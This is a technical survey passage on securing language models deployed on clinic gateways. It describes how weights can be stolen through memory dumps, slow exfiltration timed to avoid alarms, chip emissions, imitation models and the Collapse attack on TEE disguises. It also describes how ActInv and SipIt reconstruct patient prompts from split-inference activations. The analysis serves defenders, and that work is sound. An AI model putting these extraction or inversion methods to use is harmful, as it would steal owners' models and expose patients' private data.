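Copying the model from memory takes deeper access than copying a file. On a phone, attackers can get this access by installing monitoring tools on a device they own. On a gateway, they need administrator rights, which a thief might get through a debug port or a boot flaw, and a remote attacker might get through a malicious update. The attacker also has to recognise the model's format in memory, which is harder if the model uses an uncommon framework.

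Nayan and colleagues argue that this kind of attack can't be done on a large scale, because some apps need registration or a particular series of taps before they load the model. But Huang and colleagues describe another tool, DeMistify, that combines code analysis with monitoring of the running app to find, extract and reuse models from apps at scale. The limit may therefore be weaker than Nayan and colleagues suggest. Even if it holds, it does little to protect the clinic company, because a thief needs to succeed on only one gateway.

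Once the weights are readable, a program on the gateway could copy all 1.5 gigabytes to a USB drive in 15 seconds, at 100 megabytes per second. A remote attacker could try to avoid attention by sending the data slowly. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, so it could finish overnight while the clinic was closed. At a tenth of that speed, it would take about 33 hours. The company could block or flag unusual uploads, which would be easier because a gateway has few legitimate reasons to send large amounts of data. But an alarm set to catch sudden bursts of traffic would probably miss a leak this slow.

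### Recording the chip's emissions

An attacker who can't get into the software may still learn about the model from the chip's electrical activity. Alhalawani and colleagues used radio emissions from a Raspberry Pi to recover the text a model was processing. Other researchers have used such emissions to recover parts of the model itself.

*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovered architectures from Google's Edge TPU, a chip for running AI models on small devices. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered weights from the GPUs on two NVIDIA Jetson boards. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended this to tensor cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication on modern NVIDIA GPUs.

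| Attack | Target | Recordings needed | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUXtract | Google Edge TPU, 18 image-processing models | One for each layer setting tried | 99.91% of layer settings, no weights |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano, an image classifier | Up to 20 million | 9,564 weights and biases from two layers |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano, the same classifier | Up to 3 million | 316 weights from one layer |
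| Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano tensor cores, a two-layer image network | 100,000 or 300,000 on average (the paper gives both) | All 288 weights of the first layer |
| Kraken | RTX 4090 desktop GPU, the language model Llama 3.2 1B | 2 million | Strong hints about single weights |

#### Recovering the architecture

TPUXtract works through the model one layer at a time. Each layer has 5,530 possible combinations of type, size and other settings. The attacker runs each combination on the same kind of chip, records the emissions, and compares them with a recording of the victim's model. The attacker takes the best match as the answer for that layer. This takes about three hours per layer, so a 63-layer model such as MobileNet V2 would take about eight days.

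The errors were small; for example, the method identified a MobileNet V2 layer with 965 nodes as having 963. However, Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker correctly guesses which earlier layers feed into the layers that combine two inputs. The 99.91% therefore covers the layers' settings but not all of the connections between them. The attacker must also be able to load test models onto the device, which a locked gateway might not allow.

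An architecture can't produce answers without weights, but it saves a thief some design work and is a starting point for extracting the weights. These benefits are small for the clinic model, because the company fine-tuned an existing model. If that model is public, its architecture is public too.

#### Recovering the weights

BarraCUDA exploits the fact that a chip can't add up a long calculation in one step. A layer multiplies each input $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adds the results one after another, so there is a running total $s_j$:

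$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

An attacker who knows the inputs and the total so far, $s_{j-1}$, can calculate the next total for every possible value of the weight $w_j$, and how many bits in the chip would change to store it. Changing more bits uses more energy and produces a stronger signal. The attacker repeats this over many inputs and picks the value of $w_j$ whose predictions best fit the recordings. The attacker then uses that value to calculate $s_j$ and moves on to the next weight.

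The attack needs many recordings because each one contains a lot of noise from the other calculations that the GPU does at the same time. On the Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues had to remove the heatsink, and they spent 10 days collecting recordings and another day or two aligning them. Several spots on the chip leaked enough to recover weights, but they put the probe between two capacitors on the board because it was easier to position there. They assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture and had an identical device to practise on.

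After that, each weight took about six minutes of computing. They say that extracting the full classifier, which has millions of weights, was beyond their own resources but not those of a well-funded company or state. At the same rate, the clinic model's 3 billion weights would take one machine about 34,000 years. This estimate gives a sense of how much more work a language model would take than 9,564 weights, but a real attack could be faster because the work divides easily among many machines and a 4-bit weight has far fewer possible values than the 16-bit weights in this test.

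Tensor cores make the attack harder because they combine several weights before storing a result, so the attacker would have to guess all of those weights together. In Kraken, Horvath and colleagues avoided this on the small image network by placing zeros in the inputs so that only one weight affected each result. A GPU applies the same weight to many inputs at once, so they also predicted the combined signal from all of these calculations instead of just one. By combining three such moments from each recording, they identified one weight after only about 10,000 recordings.

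The Kraken paper contrasts its averages with the millions of recordings that BarraCUDA needed. The improvement is less clear on the Orin Nano, where BarraCUDA averaged 300,000 recordings for 8-bit weights. Still, Kraken attacked harder circuits running at a higher speed.

#### Why language models are harder

The trick with zeros doesn't work on a language model, because the model first turns each token into a fixed list of numbers. An attacker can choose the tokens but can't set individual numbers to zero. To test whether anything leaks, Horvath and colleagues put an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090, behind glass. They assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights and tried to identify the eighth from 5,106 possible values. In tests on three of the model's weight matrices, the correct value ranked first in one, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They describe this as proof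 that weights leak at a distance, but say that exploiting the leak isn't yet practical.

LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If the clinic company used LoRA on a public model, a thief who recognised that model could download most of the weights and would need to extract only the additions. No one in these studies extracted a complete set of LoRA weights, but designers shouldn't assume that an attacker has to recover all 3 billion weights.

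The possible defences are the same as those against recovering text. Shuffling or randomising the calculation slows it down, and metal shielding should stop an antenna across the room but not someone who can open the case. NVIDIA acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which is reasonable for a data centre but hard to do when the devices sit in 200 back rooms.

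Physical access can also give an attacker the whole model if the device sends the weights unencrypted between its components. Nayan and colleagues describe the Hermes attack, in which researchers recorded traffic on PCIe, the connection between a computer's main processor and a plug-in GPU. From that traffic, they reconstructed models with the same architecture and weights as the originals. The attack is limited by how much data the recording device can hold, and it doesn't apply where the processor and GPU share one chip. But for a gateway with a separate GPU card, it is a more realistic threat than collecting millions of radio recordings.

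### Training an imitation on the answers

An attacker can try to copy the model without access to the inside of the device. The attacker sends the model questions, records the answers, and trains another model, called a surrogate, to give the same answers. Zhao and colleagues describe how attackers do this in rounds, using what they have learned so far to choose more informative questions. The number of questions an attacker can ask is called the query budget, and much of the research is about training a better surrogate with a smaller budget.

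Companies that offer a model through the cloud can make it difficult to copy by limiting how many questions a customer asks or by looking for suspicious patterns in those questions. PRADA, a system that Nayan and colleagues describe, raises an alarm when the spread of a customer's questions looks unnatural. Another system, Prediction Poison, slightly alters the probabilities the model returns. In the reported tests, it reduced the accuracy of copies trained on those probabilities by up to 65%, while the original model lost only 1% to 2%.

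Monitoring is much weaker on a device in the attacker's possession. If a thief can get a stolen gateway to answer questions offline, nobody at headquarters will see the questions. Only the gateway's speed would limit the number of answers, and at one every five seconds it would produce about 17,000 a day. Altering the answers on the device would still work as a defense, but the clinics' staff would get altered answers too.

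The evidence on how good the surrogate would be is mixed. Zhao and colleagues cite research that reproduced performance similar to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with few resources, so imitation works to some extent for language models. But most of the work that Nayan and colleagues reviewed used images, mainly from standard test collections. When they tried published extraction methods and defences on real-world models, some performed worse than their papers had reported.

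The quality of the copy also depends on what the attacker thinks to ask. Someone with a list of common medical questions could probably imitate the clinic model's everyday answers, but its behaviour in rare cases, where the company's private data may have helped most, would be much harder to capture.

An imperfect surrogate can still cause harm. Huang and colleagues describe Smart App Attack, which uses close imitations of the models in Android apps, built from the public models that the apps' developers had adapted. Misleading inputs designed with these imitations fooled the real models in 38 of 53 apps.

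A thief who already has the clinic's weights doesn't need to train an imitation of that model, but could train one of the larger cloud model by querying it with the gateway's credentials. The cloud company can limit the number of queries and cancel the credentials.

### Obfuscation, authorisation and watermarks

Obfuscation makes a model harder to find or understand without encrypting it. ModelObfuscator, for example, renames parts of the model, hides its parameters and adds unnecessary layers and connections. According to Huang and colleagues, it slowed the model by only about 1% but increased memory use by about 20%. Its developers later found that an attacker could defeat it by watching the model run. With their replacement, DynaMO, an attacker could still extract 52.52% of the weights, down from 98.76%. As with encryption, the basic problem is that the device has to carry out the original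 calculation, however confusing the file looks.

Authorisation ties a model to a particular app or device. MMGuard changes a model so that it gives correct answers only with a key derived from the app's signature, so a thief who copies only the file gets a model that doesn't work. The app also refuses to run a model that someone has altered. In tests, MMGuard protected 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to the model's start-up time. But the app generates the key and performs the checks on the device, so an attacker who controls the device can study that code and imitate or remove it. Authorisation can stop a casual thief and makes large-scale theft more work, but it doesn't reliably stop an expert who wants one particular model.

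A watermark can help a model's owner detect a stolen copy, but it doesn't prevent theft. The owner changes the model slightly so that it gives an unusual response to certain secret inputs. If the owner later suspects that a competitor is using a stolen copy, it can send those inputs to the competitor's product and look for the same response. The watermarking method THEMIS achieved a success rate of over 80% across the settings its developers tested. However, it could reduce accuracy on normal inputs by as much as 12.76% when the developers had no labelled data, which would be a serious loss for a model that answers clinical questions.

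Huang and colleagues warn that converting a stolen model to another framework might also erase its watermark, and that a thief might hide the mark by putting software in front of the model that changes its inputs or outputs. The owner also can't test a model that the thief only uses privately. If the clinic company uses watermarks, it could put a different one in each of the 200 copies. A match would then show which gateway the model came from, though by then the company could no longer get the model back.

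## Can secure hardware on the device hide the model?

An attacker who controls the device can copy a model once ordinary software has decrypted it, but a trusted execution environment (TEE) could keep the decrypted weights out of reach. Many phones and embedded boards have a TEE called Arm TrustZone, and some Intel processors have one called SGX. But chip makers designed these TEEs mainly for small jobs, such as storing keys, and running a language model is a much larger one.

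### Why the whole model rarely fits

The TEE on a phone or laptop usually has little protected memory and no access to the GPU. In *Amulet*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models on a laptop with SGX and found the language models too large to load into its TEE. One of them, BERT, has only about 110 million weights, far fewer than the clinic model.

A device can get around the memory limit by loading the model in pieces, but moving data in and out takes a lot of time, and the device still can't use the GPU. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) measured the slowdown on a desktop computer, using a version of Meta's LLaMA-2 cut down to four layers. The model produced 17.4 tokens a second on the GPU and 1.81 in the TEE. At those speeds, a 200-token answer would take about 12 seconds on the GPU and nearly two minutes in the TEE, and a full-sized model would take even longer.

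### Disguising the weights

Most designs therefore split the work between the TEE and the device's ordinary GPU. A language model spends most of its time multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers), which GPUs do quickly. The TEE disguises the weight matrices and sends them to the GPU, which does the multiplications. The TEE then removes the effect of the disguise from the results and does the smaller calculations between multiplications. An attacker who controls the device can read everything on the GPU, but should find only disguised weights.

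Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, write the requirement as

$$R(X \cdot O(W)) = XW$$

where $X$ is the input to a layer, $W$ is its weight matrix, $O$ is the disguise and $R$ is the recovery step inside the TEE.

The recovery step has to take much less computation than the multiplication that the TEE offloads to the GPU. Suppose the TEE adds a completely random matrix $Z$ to the weights. The GPU returns $XW + XZ$, and the TEE has to subtract $XZ$. This hides the weights very well, but calculating $XZ$ takes as much work as calculating $XW$, so offloading saves the TEE no work. Practical schemes use disguises with a simpler structure, which an attacker can try to exploit.

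Zhou and colleagues found four basic disguises in the schemes they analysed:

| Disguise | What the TEE does to the weights | How it corrects the result | Schemes that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask, $S$ | Adds secret numbers to a small fraction of the entries | Subtracts $XS$, which is quick because $S$ is mostly zeros | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
| Low-rank mask, $L$ | Adds a matrix whose columns are all combinations of a few secret columns | Subtracts $XL$, which is quick because $L$ splits into two thin matrices | LoRO, ArrowCloak |
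| Column scaling, $D$ | Multiplies each column by a secret number | Divides each column of the result by the same number | Soter, TSQP, ArrowCloak |
| Column permutation, $\Pi$ | Puts the columns in a secret order | Puts the columns of the result back in order | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak |

They also proved that any efficient combination of these, in any order, has the form

$$O(W) = (W + S + L)D\Pi$$

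Repeating the disguises doesn't create a new kind of protection. Two reorderings in a row amount to a single reordering, and two sparse masks add up to another sparse mask. An attack that works on the general form therefore threatens every scheme in the table.

### A small example

Take a layer with only four weights, and leave out the two masks:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

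The TEE multiplies the first column of $W$ by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps them. The GPU receives

$$O(W) = WD\Pi = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 15 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input $X = [1, 1]$, the GPU adds up each column and returns $[20, 4]$. The TEE swaps the two numbers back to get $[4, 20]$, then divides them by 2 and 5 to get $[2, 4]$. This is correct, since $XW = [2+0,\ 1+3] = [2, 4]$.

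The TEE must also keep this answer secret. Otherwise, attackers could enter $[1, 0]$ to get $[2, 1]$, the first row of $W$, and then enter $[0, 1]$ to get the second row.

The disguised matrix contains none of the original weight columns, but each of its columns points in the same direction as an original one. The disguised column $(5, 15)$ is 5 times the original column $(1, 3)$, and $(4, 0)$ is 2 times $(2, 0)$. The disguise changed only the columns' lengths and order.

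This matters because companies often fine-tune a public model, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Suppose the matching columns in the public model are $(2, 0.1)$ and $(1, 2.8)$. An attacker can compare the columns' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two columns point the same way. The disguised column $(5, 15)$ scores almost 1 against $(1, 2.8)$ and only 0.36 against $(2, 0.1)$, so it must be the second column. Shrinking it to the length of the public column gives about $(0.94, 2.82)$, which is already close to the secret $(1, 3)$.

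### How Collapse removes all four disguises

Column matching of this kind was known before 2026. ArrowCloak's designers had used it in an attack called ArrowMatch, and they added a low-rank mask to ArrowCloak to change the columns' directions. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, an attack that also removes the masks.

Collapse assumes that the attacker controls everything on the device except the TEE. The attacker lets the model run normally and records what reaches the GPU. Because many schemes change their keys regularly, the attacker can collect several differently disguised copies of the same weights, called views. The attacker also knows which public model the owner started from, and can query the protected model to label a small set of examples. This set is at most 1% of the size of the original training data, or about 670 examples for SST-2, one of the paper's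 benchmarks. A thief who gets a stolen gateway running could meet all of these conditions if the clinic company fine-tuned a public model.

The attack has three stages:

1. **Align the views.** The attacker puts a block of columns from one view next to a block from another and calculates the rank, which is the number of independent directions among them. If both blocks come from the same original columns, the rank is low because many directions repeat. With 32 columns from each view and masks of rank 2, a perfect match gives a rank of 36, and each column that doesn't match adds one. By swapping columns and recalculating, the attacker works out which column in one view corresponds to which in the other.
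2. **Remove the low-rank mask.** The attacker takes two separate sets of columns from the same pair of views. The weights in the two sets point in different directions, so the only directions they have in common come from the masks. With four aligned views, the attacker has enough information to calculate the masks and subtract them.
3. **Compare with the public model.** The attacker uses column directions to restore the original order and column lengths to estimate the scaling. Entries that differ unusually from the public model probably belong to the sparse mask, so the attacker replaces them with the public values. Fine-tuning on the small labelled set then corrects most of the remaining errors.

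The low-rank mask fails because it affects only a few directions. In BERT, each column of the attacked matrices is a vector in a 768-dimensional space. A mask of rank 2 can disturb only two of those dimensions, which leaves 766 untouched.

Zhou and colleagues tried Collapse on four models, the largest with 1.54 billion weights, and four classification tasks. These are the averages over ten combinations of model and task:

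| What the attacker starts from | Accuracy of the resulting model |
|---|---|
| The original weights, without any disguise | 91.1% |
| Weights disguised with LoRO, after Collapse | 90.6% |
| Weights disguised with TSQP, after Collapse | 90.5% |
| Weights disguised with ArrowCloak, after Collapse | 90.3% |
| Weights with all four disguises, after Collapse | 90.0% |
| The public model only | 62.5% |
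| Disguised weights, without Collapse | About 40% |

These schemes could look secure because, as the last row shows, an attacker who fine-tuned the disguised weights directly would do worse than one who ignored them and started from the public model. After Collapse, though, ArrowCloak, LoRO and TSQP each lowered the attacker's result by less than a percentage point.

In three runs on BERT, Collapse put all the columns in the right order and recovered the low-rank mask almost exactly. It also found over 99% of the entries that the sparse mask had changed, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain its success. The recovered weights are much closer to the originals than an ordinary surrogate's would be. That could make membership inference easier, although Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

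The evidence has gaps. The accuracy figures come from one run per setting, and the researchers tested the weight disguises rather than complete commercial products. They also didn't test the quality of longer generated text, which the clinic model produces. But the attack on the disguise depends on matrix algebra that is the same whether a model classifies a sentence or writes a paragraph, so there is little reason to expect text generation to be safer.

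A model that isn't based on a public one should be harder to attack, because the attacker would have nothing to compare the columns with in stage 3. Few companies the size of the clinic chain could afford to train one. Hiding which public model a company used as its base is also difficult, because attackers can often identify it from the answers it gives.

Changing the keys more often doesn't help either, because every change gives the attacker another view of the same weights, and Collapse needs four views. Frequent changes make sense with ordinary encryption, where an old message doesn't help an attacker read a new one. A scheme with one fixed key isn't necessarily safer, since TSQP never changes its scaling and has no mask for the first two stages to remove.

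### Mixing the columns

Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that combines columns, so that their original directions no longer appear. In the small example, the TEE could multiply the weights by a secret mixing matrix $M$:

$$WM = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 5 \\ 6 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Neither $(4, 6)$ nor $(5, 9)$ points in the same direction as an original column. For the input $[1, 1]$, the GPU returns $[10, 14]$, and the TEE multiplies this by the inverse of $M$ to get $[2, 4]$ again. In a real layer, each disguised column combines only two of the originals, which keeps the inverse cheap to apply. The full scheme mixes the rows as well:

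$$O(W) = M_X^{-1}(W + L + S)M_W$$

The TEE multiplies the input by $M_X$ before sending it to the GPU, so that the row mixing cancels out.

Against this scheme, the average accuracy of a model stolen with Collapse fell to 62.2%, about the same as starting from the public model. In one case, a 490-million-weight model on SST-2, the attacker still reached 66.9%, compared with 51.2% from the public model alone. Other results were well below the public-model baseline, but this isn't extra protection, because an attacker can always discard the disguised weights and use the public model.

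The bigger caveat is that Zhou and colleagues, as they acknowledge, ran Collapse without adapting it to the new scheme, and they don't claim that the scheme is secure in general. ArrowCloak also looked strong against the attacks its designers knew about. An attacker who knew that the new scheme mixes columns could look for pairs of public columns that account for each disguised column. Zhou and colleagues raise a similar concern about GroupCover, an earlier scheme that mixes groups of columns, because the public model may help an attacker guess the groups. Their own scheme chooses the pairs at random and also mixes the rows, which should make guessing harder, but they leave such attacks to future work.

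The new scheme takes about as long to run as ArrowCloak. In a prototype, one block of BERT took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. The GPU accounted for only about 5 milliseconds. Almost all the rest went on disguising inputs, moving data and correcting results in the TEE. The prototype was written in Python, and a commercial version would probably be faster, but a fast GPU helps little if the TEE has to do work after every multiplication.

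### Protecting selected parts

Another way to save time is to protect only the parts of the model that a thief most needs. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) selects these parts by tensor, a single block of weights within a layer. It scores each tensor by how much it contributed to training and how far fine-tuning shifted the features the model attends to. A tensor that is important but almost unchanged gets a low score, since the thief can get a similar one from the public model. The designer then simulates a theft and protects more tensors until the stolen model performs nearly as badly as it would if the TEE hid everything.

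TensorShield was much faster than schemes that protect every layer, and in its developers' tests it gave almost the same protection. But it chooses which tensors to protect using a simulated attack. A thief with a better method, or with more than the 1% of data that the simulation assumes, might be able to exploit tensors that looked harmless. These unprotected tensors are also exact copies of the company's fine-tuned weights. TensorShield also puts some of the protected tensors on the GPU in disguise, so their security depends on how strong the disguise is.

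SecureInfer divides the model by function. It keeps the most revealing parts in the TEE, including the attention projections (the weights that help the model decide which earlier words matter) and any LoRA additions. The GPU handles other calculations, and random masks hide the values that pass between the TEE and the GPU. This raised the speed of the four-layer LLaMA-2 from 1.81 to 8.44 tokens a second.

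The security test was fairly limited, however. Nayan, Zhang and Sun tested SecureInfer against an attacker who asks the model questions and trains an imitation on the answers. SecureInfer made the imitation worse partly by slightly randomising its outputs, which has nothing to do with the TEE. The test didn't measure how much an attacker could learn by recording the GPU's data, which is the main risk when someone has the device.

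The discussion of LoRA is still useful for the clinics. If the company fine-tuned a public model with LoRA, the TEE would need to hold only the weights LoRA adds. It would also have to mask their inputs and outputs, because an attacker who saw enough of both could calculate the weights with simple algebra.

### Keeping the disguise on between layers

Amulet avoids the repeated trips to the TEE. Mao and colleagues mix both the input and the weights with dense random matrices, and choose these so that they cancel from one layer to the next:

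$$(PXQ_0)(Q_0^{-1}WQ_1) = P(XW)Q_1$$

The GPU computes a disguised version of the right answer and passes it straight to the next layer, whose weights start with $Q_1^{-1}$, which cancels $Q_1$. The TEE acts only twice, to disguise the original input and to recover the final output. Amulet can therefore use completely random matrices without the TEE having to compute with them at every layer.

Functions that are applied to each number separately, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, don't work on a mixture. So Amulet converts the mixture into a larger, shuffled matrix, applies the function there and mixes the result again. This extra work on the GPU is the main reason Amulet is slower than an unprotected model.

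The disguised model is also larger. ResNet-18, a small image model, grew by 32%, while the larger ResNet-152 roughly tripled in size. Amulet needs fresh random matrices for every inference, and preparing them took 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 model. Mao and colleagues suggest preparing them while the device is idle, and they exclude this time from their speed figures. That seems reasonable for the classification task they used to test language models, but a chatbot runs the model once for every token, so it might use up the prepared matrices quickly.

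Amulet has a mathematical proof behind it, which most of these schemes lack. Mao and colleagues prove that the disguised weights of a single layer reveal nothing about the originals. They argue that the same is true of the whole model, but their formulas for attention layers suggest that it isn't quite. The weight matrix $W_v$ becomes $N^{-1}W_vK$, and the matrix $W_o$ becomes $K^{-1}W_oN$, where $N$ and $K$ are secret. Multiplying the two disguised matrices gives

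$$N^{-1}(W_vW_o)N$$

which has the same eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches what it multiplies) as $W_vW_o$. An attacker can therefore calculate these eigenvalues exactly. That is very far from recovering the weights, and Amulet may still be the strongest design here, since Collapse relies on column directions that Amulet destroys. But "no leakage" is too strong a claim for the complete model.

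*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) presents a scheme for image models. It breaks each convolution kernel (a small grid of weights that scans an image) into shared pieces and a remainder, adds decoy kernels and shuffles them all. The TEE stores the record of which pieces to combine and which to ignore. The scheme doesn't cover the attention layers that language models depend on, so the clinics couldn't use it. Its reported results also need checking, because the preprint still contains a note to fill in a missing figure.

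| Design | Tested on | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the TEE | Four-layer LLaMA-2 | About a tenth of the GPU's speed |
| SecureInfer | Four-layer LLaMA-2 | About half of the GPU's speed |
| TensorShield | Four neural networks on two hardware platforms | On average 5.85 times as fast as protecting every layer |
| Amulet | Image models, BERT and GPT-2 | 2.8 to 4.8 times the delay of an unprotected model on the GPU |
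| MirageNet | Small image models | About 71% of the speed of a plain TEE-GPU system, compared with 56% for GroupCover |

These tests used different models, machines and baselines, so we can't tell from the figures which design is fastest. The largest model in any of the tests had about half as many weights in total as the clinics' model, and the language models came close to it only in the number of weights per layer.

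All of these designs also depend on the TEE being secure. Most of the papers explicitly exclude side channels, although Zhou and colleagues cite HyperTheft, an attack that recovered weights from TEE-protected networks by studying changes in encrypted memory. Software flaws matter too, since Kaiser got the disk passphrase on Jetson boards without breaking the TEE's isolation.

### Running everything in a protected virtual machine

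A protected virtual machine could avoid the need for disguises. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer, with its own operating system and share of the device's memory. A small program called a hypervisor runs beneath the phone's main operating system and stops it from reading that memory. Since a virtual machine can use ordinary memory, it can be much larger than a traditional TEE. But to run a language model quickly, it also needs a GPU or AI chip that the main operating system can't observe while the model is running.

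On 7 October 2026, Google announced AISeal, a system of this kind for Android. According to *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026), AISeal keeps personal data in a protected virtual machine, which should keep the data secret even if an attacker takes over the whole main operating system. The part available at launch was an encrypted store and search index for personal data, such as information from emails, messages and calendars. Google's example used its AppSearch database, but phone makers can use their own.

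AISeal does not yet run the language model inside the protected machine, so a model that uses the stored data has to run somewhere else. Ang and Jiang say local inference will come through "future integrations with AICore", Android's service for running AI models on the device. Once Google adds this, an assistant could search someone's calendar and summarise it inside the protected machine, and only the summary would leave.

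Google designed AISeal to protect the user's data from a compromised phone. The same isolation could also help hide the model from the phone's owner if the provider encrypted the weights and released the key only to an approved virtual machine, but Ang and Jiang don't present AISeal as a way to do this.

The hypervisor, pKVM, has a SESIP Level 5 security certification. According to a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, this means evaluators found it resistant to skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge. The certificate covers the hypervisor, so it doesn't show that every program in the protected machine is safe or that an assistant will never put private information in its final answer.

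Support also varies between phones. Android Authority reported that new chips launching with Android 15 must support Android's virtualisation system, but protected virtual machines were optional in the requirements it saw. Google says it will require phone makers to use isolation that meets pKVM's security level for various security functions. Today, a developer who wants to rely on protected virtual machines has to check whether each phone model supports them and decide what to do on phones that don't.

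## What does the traffic between device and cloud reveal?

A protected virtual machine can keep a patient's notes secret on the device, but it does not protect what the device sends to the cloud. Split inference avoids sending the text itself. Suppose the clinic company uses it for hard cases, with each gateway running the first few layers of the cloud company's larger model and sending only the activations. The clinic company would need to know whether sending activations still amounts to handing over patient data.

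### What the server receives

When a clinician types a question, the gateway splits it into tokens, looks up each token's embedding (a fixed list of numbers that represents the token), and runs these lists through its layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "pain" comes out differently after "chest" than after "knee". The server receives the resulting lists, one per token, which are called activations.

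Cunningham's system splits the 32-layer model Mistral 7B between a local machine and a server. For each token, the local machine sends a list of 4,096 numbers, which takes up about 8 kilobytes. It sends a 100-token question once, as about 800 kilobytes, and then one more list for each token of the answer. The server never receives text, and Cunningham argues that reconstructing the input is "computationally intractable without access to the embedding matrices", the tables that turn tokens into numbers.

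That condition matters a lot because the server often has access to the embedding matrix. Anyone can download a public model's matrix, and a company that built its own model already has it.

### Searching for the matching prompt

ActInv, an attack Fan and Wang published in May 2026, assumes that the server has a copy of the embedding matrix and all the layers on the device. This is realistic for the clinics, since the cloud company built the model, and for Untukmu.AI, whose customers' devices run the first layer of a public model.

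The server can't try every possible prompt, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with length. Instead, it starts with a random list of numbers for each token and runs these through its own copy of the device's layers. It compares the result with the activations it received, adjusts the numbers to bring the two closer, and repeats this 2,000 times. In symbols, it looks for

$$\hat{h}_0^* = \arg\min_{\hat{h}_0} \mathrm{Dist}\big(F_C(\hat{h}_0),\ h_{Q_1}\big)$$

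where $F_C$ stands for the device's layers, $h_{Q_1}$ for the activations it received and $\hat{h}_0$ for its current guess at the embeddings. For each position, the server then picks the token whose real embedding is closest to the final guess.

For example, suppose "cough" has the embedding $(1, 3)$, "fever" has $(2, 1)$, and the device's only layer turns $(a, b)$ into $(a+b,\ a-b)$. For "cough", the server receives $(4, -2)$. Its first guess, $(2, 2)$, gives $(4, 0)$, which is too far off. After some adjustment it reaches $(1.1, 2.9)$, which gives $(4, -1.8)$. The nearest embedding is that of "cough", so the server recovers the word without matching the activations exactly.

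Fan and Wang tested the attack with five layers on the device. One of their two datasets, iCliniq, contains conversations between patients and doctors, and its prompts average 112 tokens. On Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 30 billion weights, more than 99.7% of the tokens in the reconstructions were correct, and the reconstructions contained at least 98% of the original tokens. The attack did worst on a small Falcon3 model, where it recovered 92%. Splitting a model this way therefore gives almost no privacy against a server that knows the device's layers.

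The attack took about seven minutes per prompt on the 8-billion-weight model, using one high-end gaming graphics card and prompts that averaged only 36 tokens. At that rate, a curious administrator with one such card could read about 200 short prompts a day. That is too slow for mass surveillance but fast enough to target a particular patient.

### Why activations identify the prompt

A language model as a whole almost surely preserves the information in its input, even though many of its steps discard information when viewed on their own. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

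Their proof takes two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and measures the gap between the activations each produces at its last token. The gap depends on the model's weights, $\theta$:

$$g(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

If $g(\theta)$ is zero, the model represents the two prompts identically. The usual building blocks of a language model are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so $g$ is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a set that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the prompts. Training starts from random weights, and they also prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, can't move the weights into that set.

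The paper tested the theorem on six models by comparing the activations of 100,000 prompts in about five billion pairs, and found no exceptions. It also turned the theorem into an attack called SipIt. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so SipIt can recover the prompt from left to right. It tries candidates for the first token until one gives the right activations, then keeps that token and moves on to the next. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, an old, small model, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

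The theorem has limits that matter for a defender. Different activations can still be very close together, and SipIt is only guaranteed to work if any noise is less than half the smallest gap between two candidate tokens. Fan and Wang present the theorem as a foundation for ActInv, but it doesn't guarantee that their attack will succeed, and the evidence for ActInv is its success in tests. The theorem covers prompts made of whole tokens, while ActInv searches through all the values in between, where a wrong answer could in principle match just as well.

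Running more layers on the device doesn't necessarily help either. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) attacked activations taken after 16 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. In their tests, a direct search like ActInv's had trouble at that depth because the suggested adjustments became enormous. Limiting the search to combinations of a fixed set of basic patterns kept the adjustments stable.

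On the 25 longest prompts in one medical dataset, the best settings gave an F1 score (a combined measure of correct and missing tokens) of 96.7 out of 100. None of the long reconstructions was perfect. In one, "friend" became "boyfriend" because the two words have similar embeddings. An error like that could mislead someone reading a counselling note, but the reconstruction would still contain most of the note.

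### When the server lacks the device's layers

Cunningham tested a weaker attacker, a server that doesn't have the weights of the local layers. This server can't check a guess by running it through the same layers. It has to learn from examples which activations go with which tokens. With about 880 examples, a small neural network reached these results:

| Layers on the local machine before the split | Tokens recovered |
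|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8% |
| 4 | 44.3% |
| 6 | 44.8% |
| 8 | 34.8% |

The test set had only 221 samples, and results varied by about 10% between runs, so the table supports a decline from two layers to eight but is weak evidence about the steps in between. Always guessing common tokens would score about 3% to 5%.

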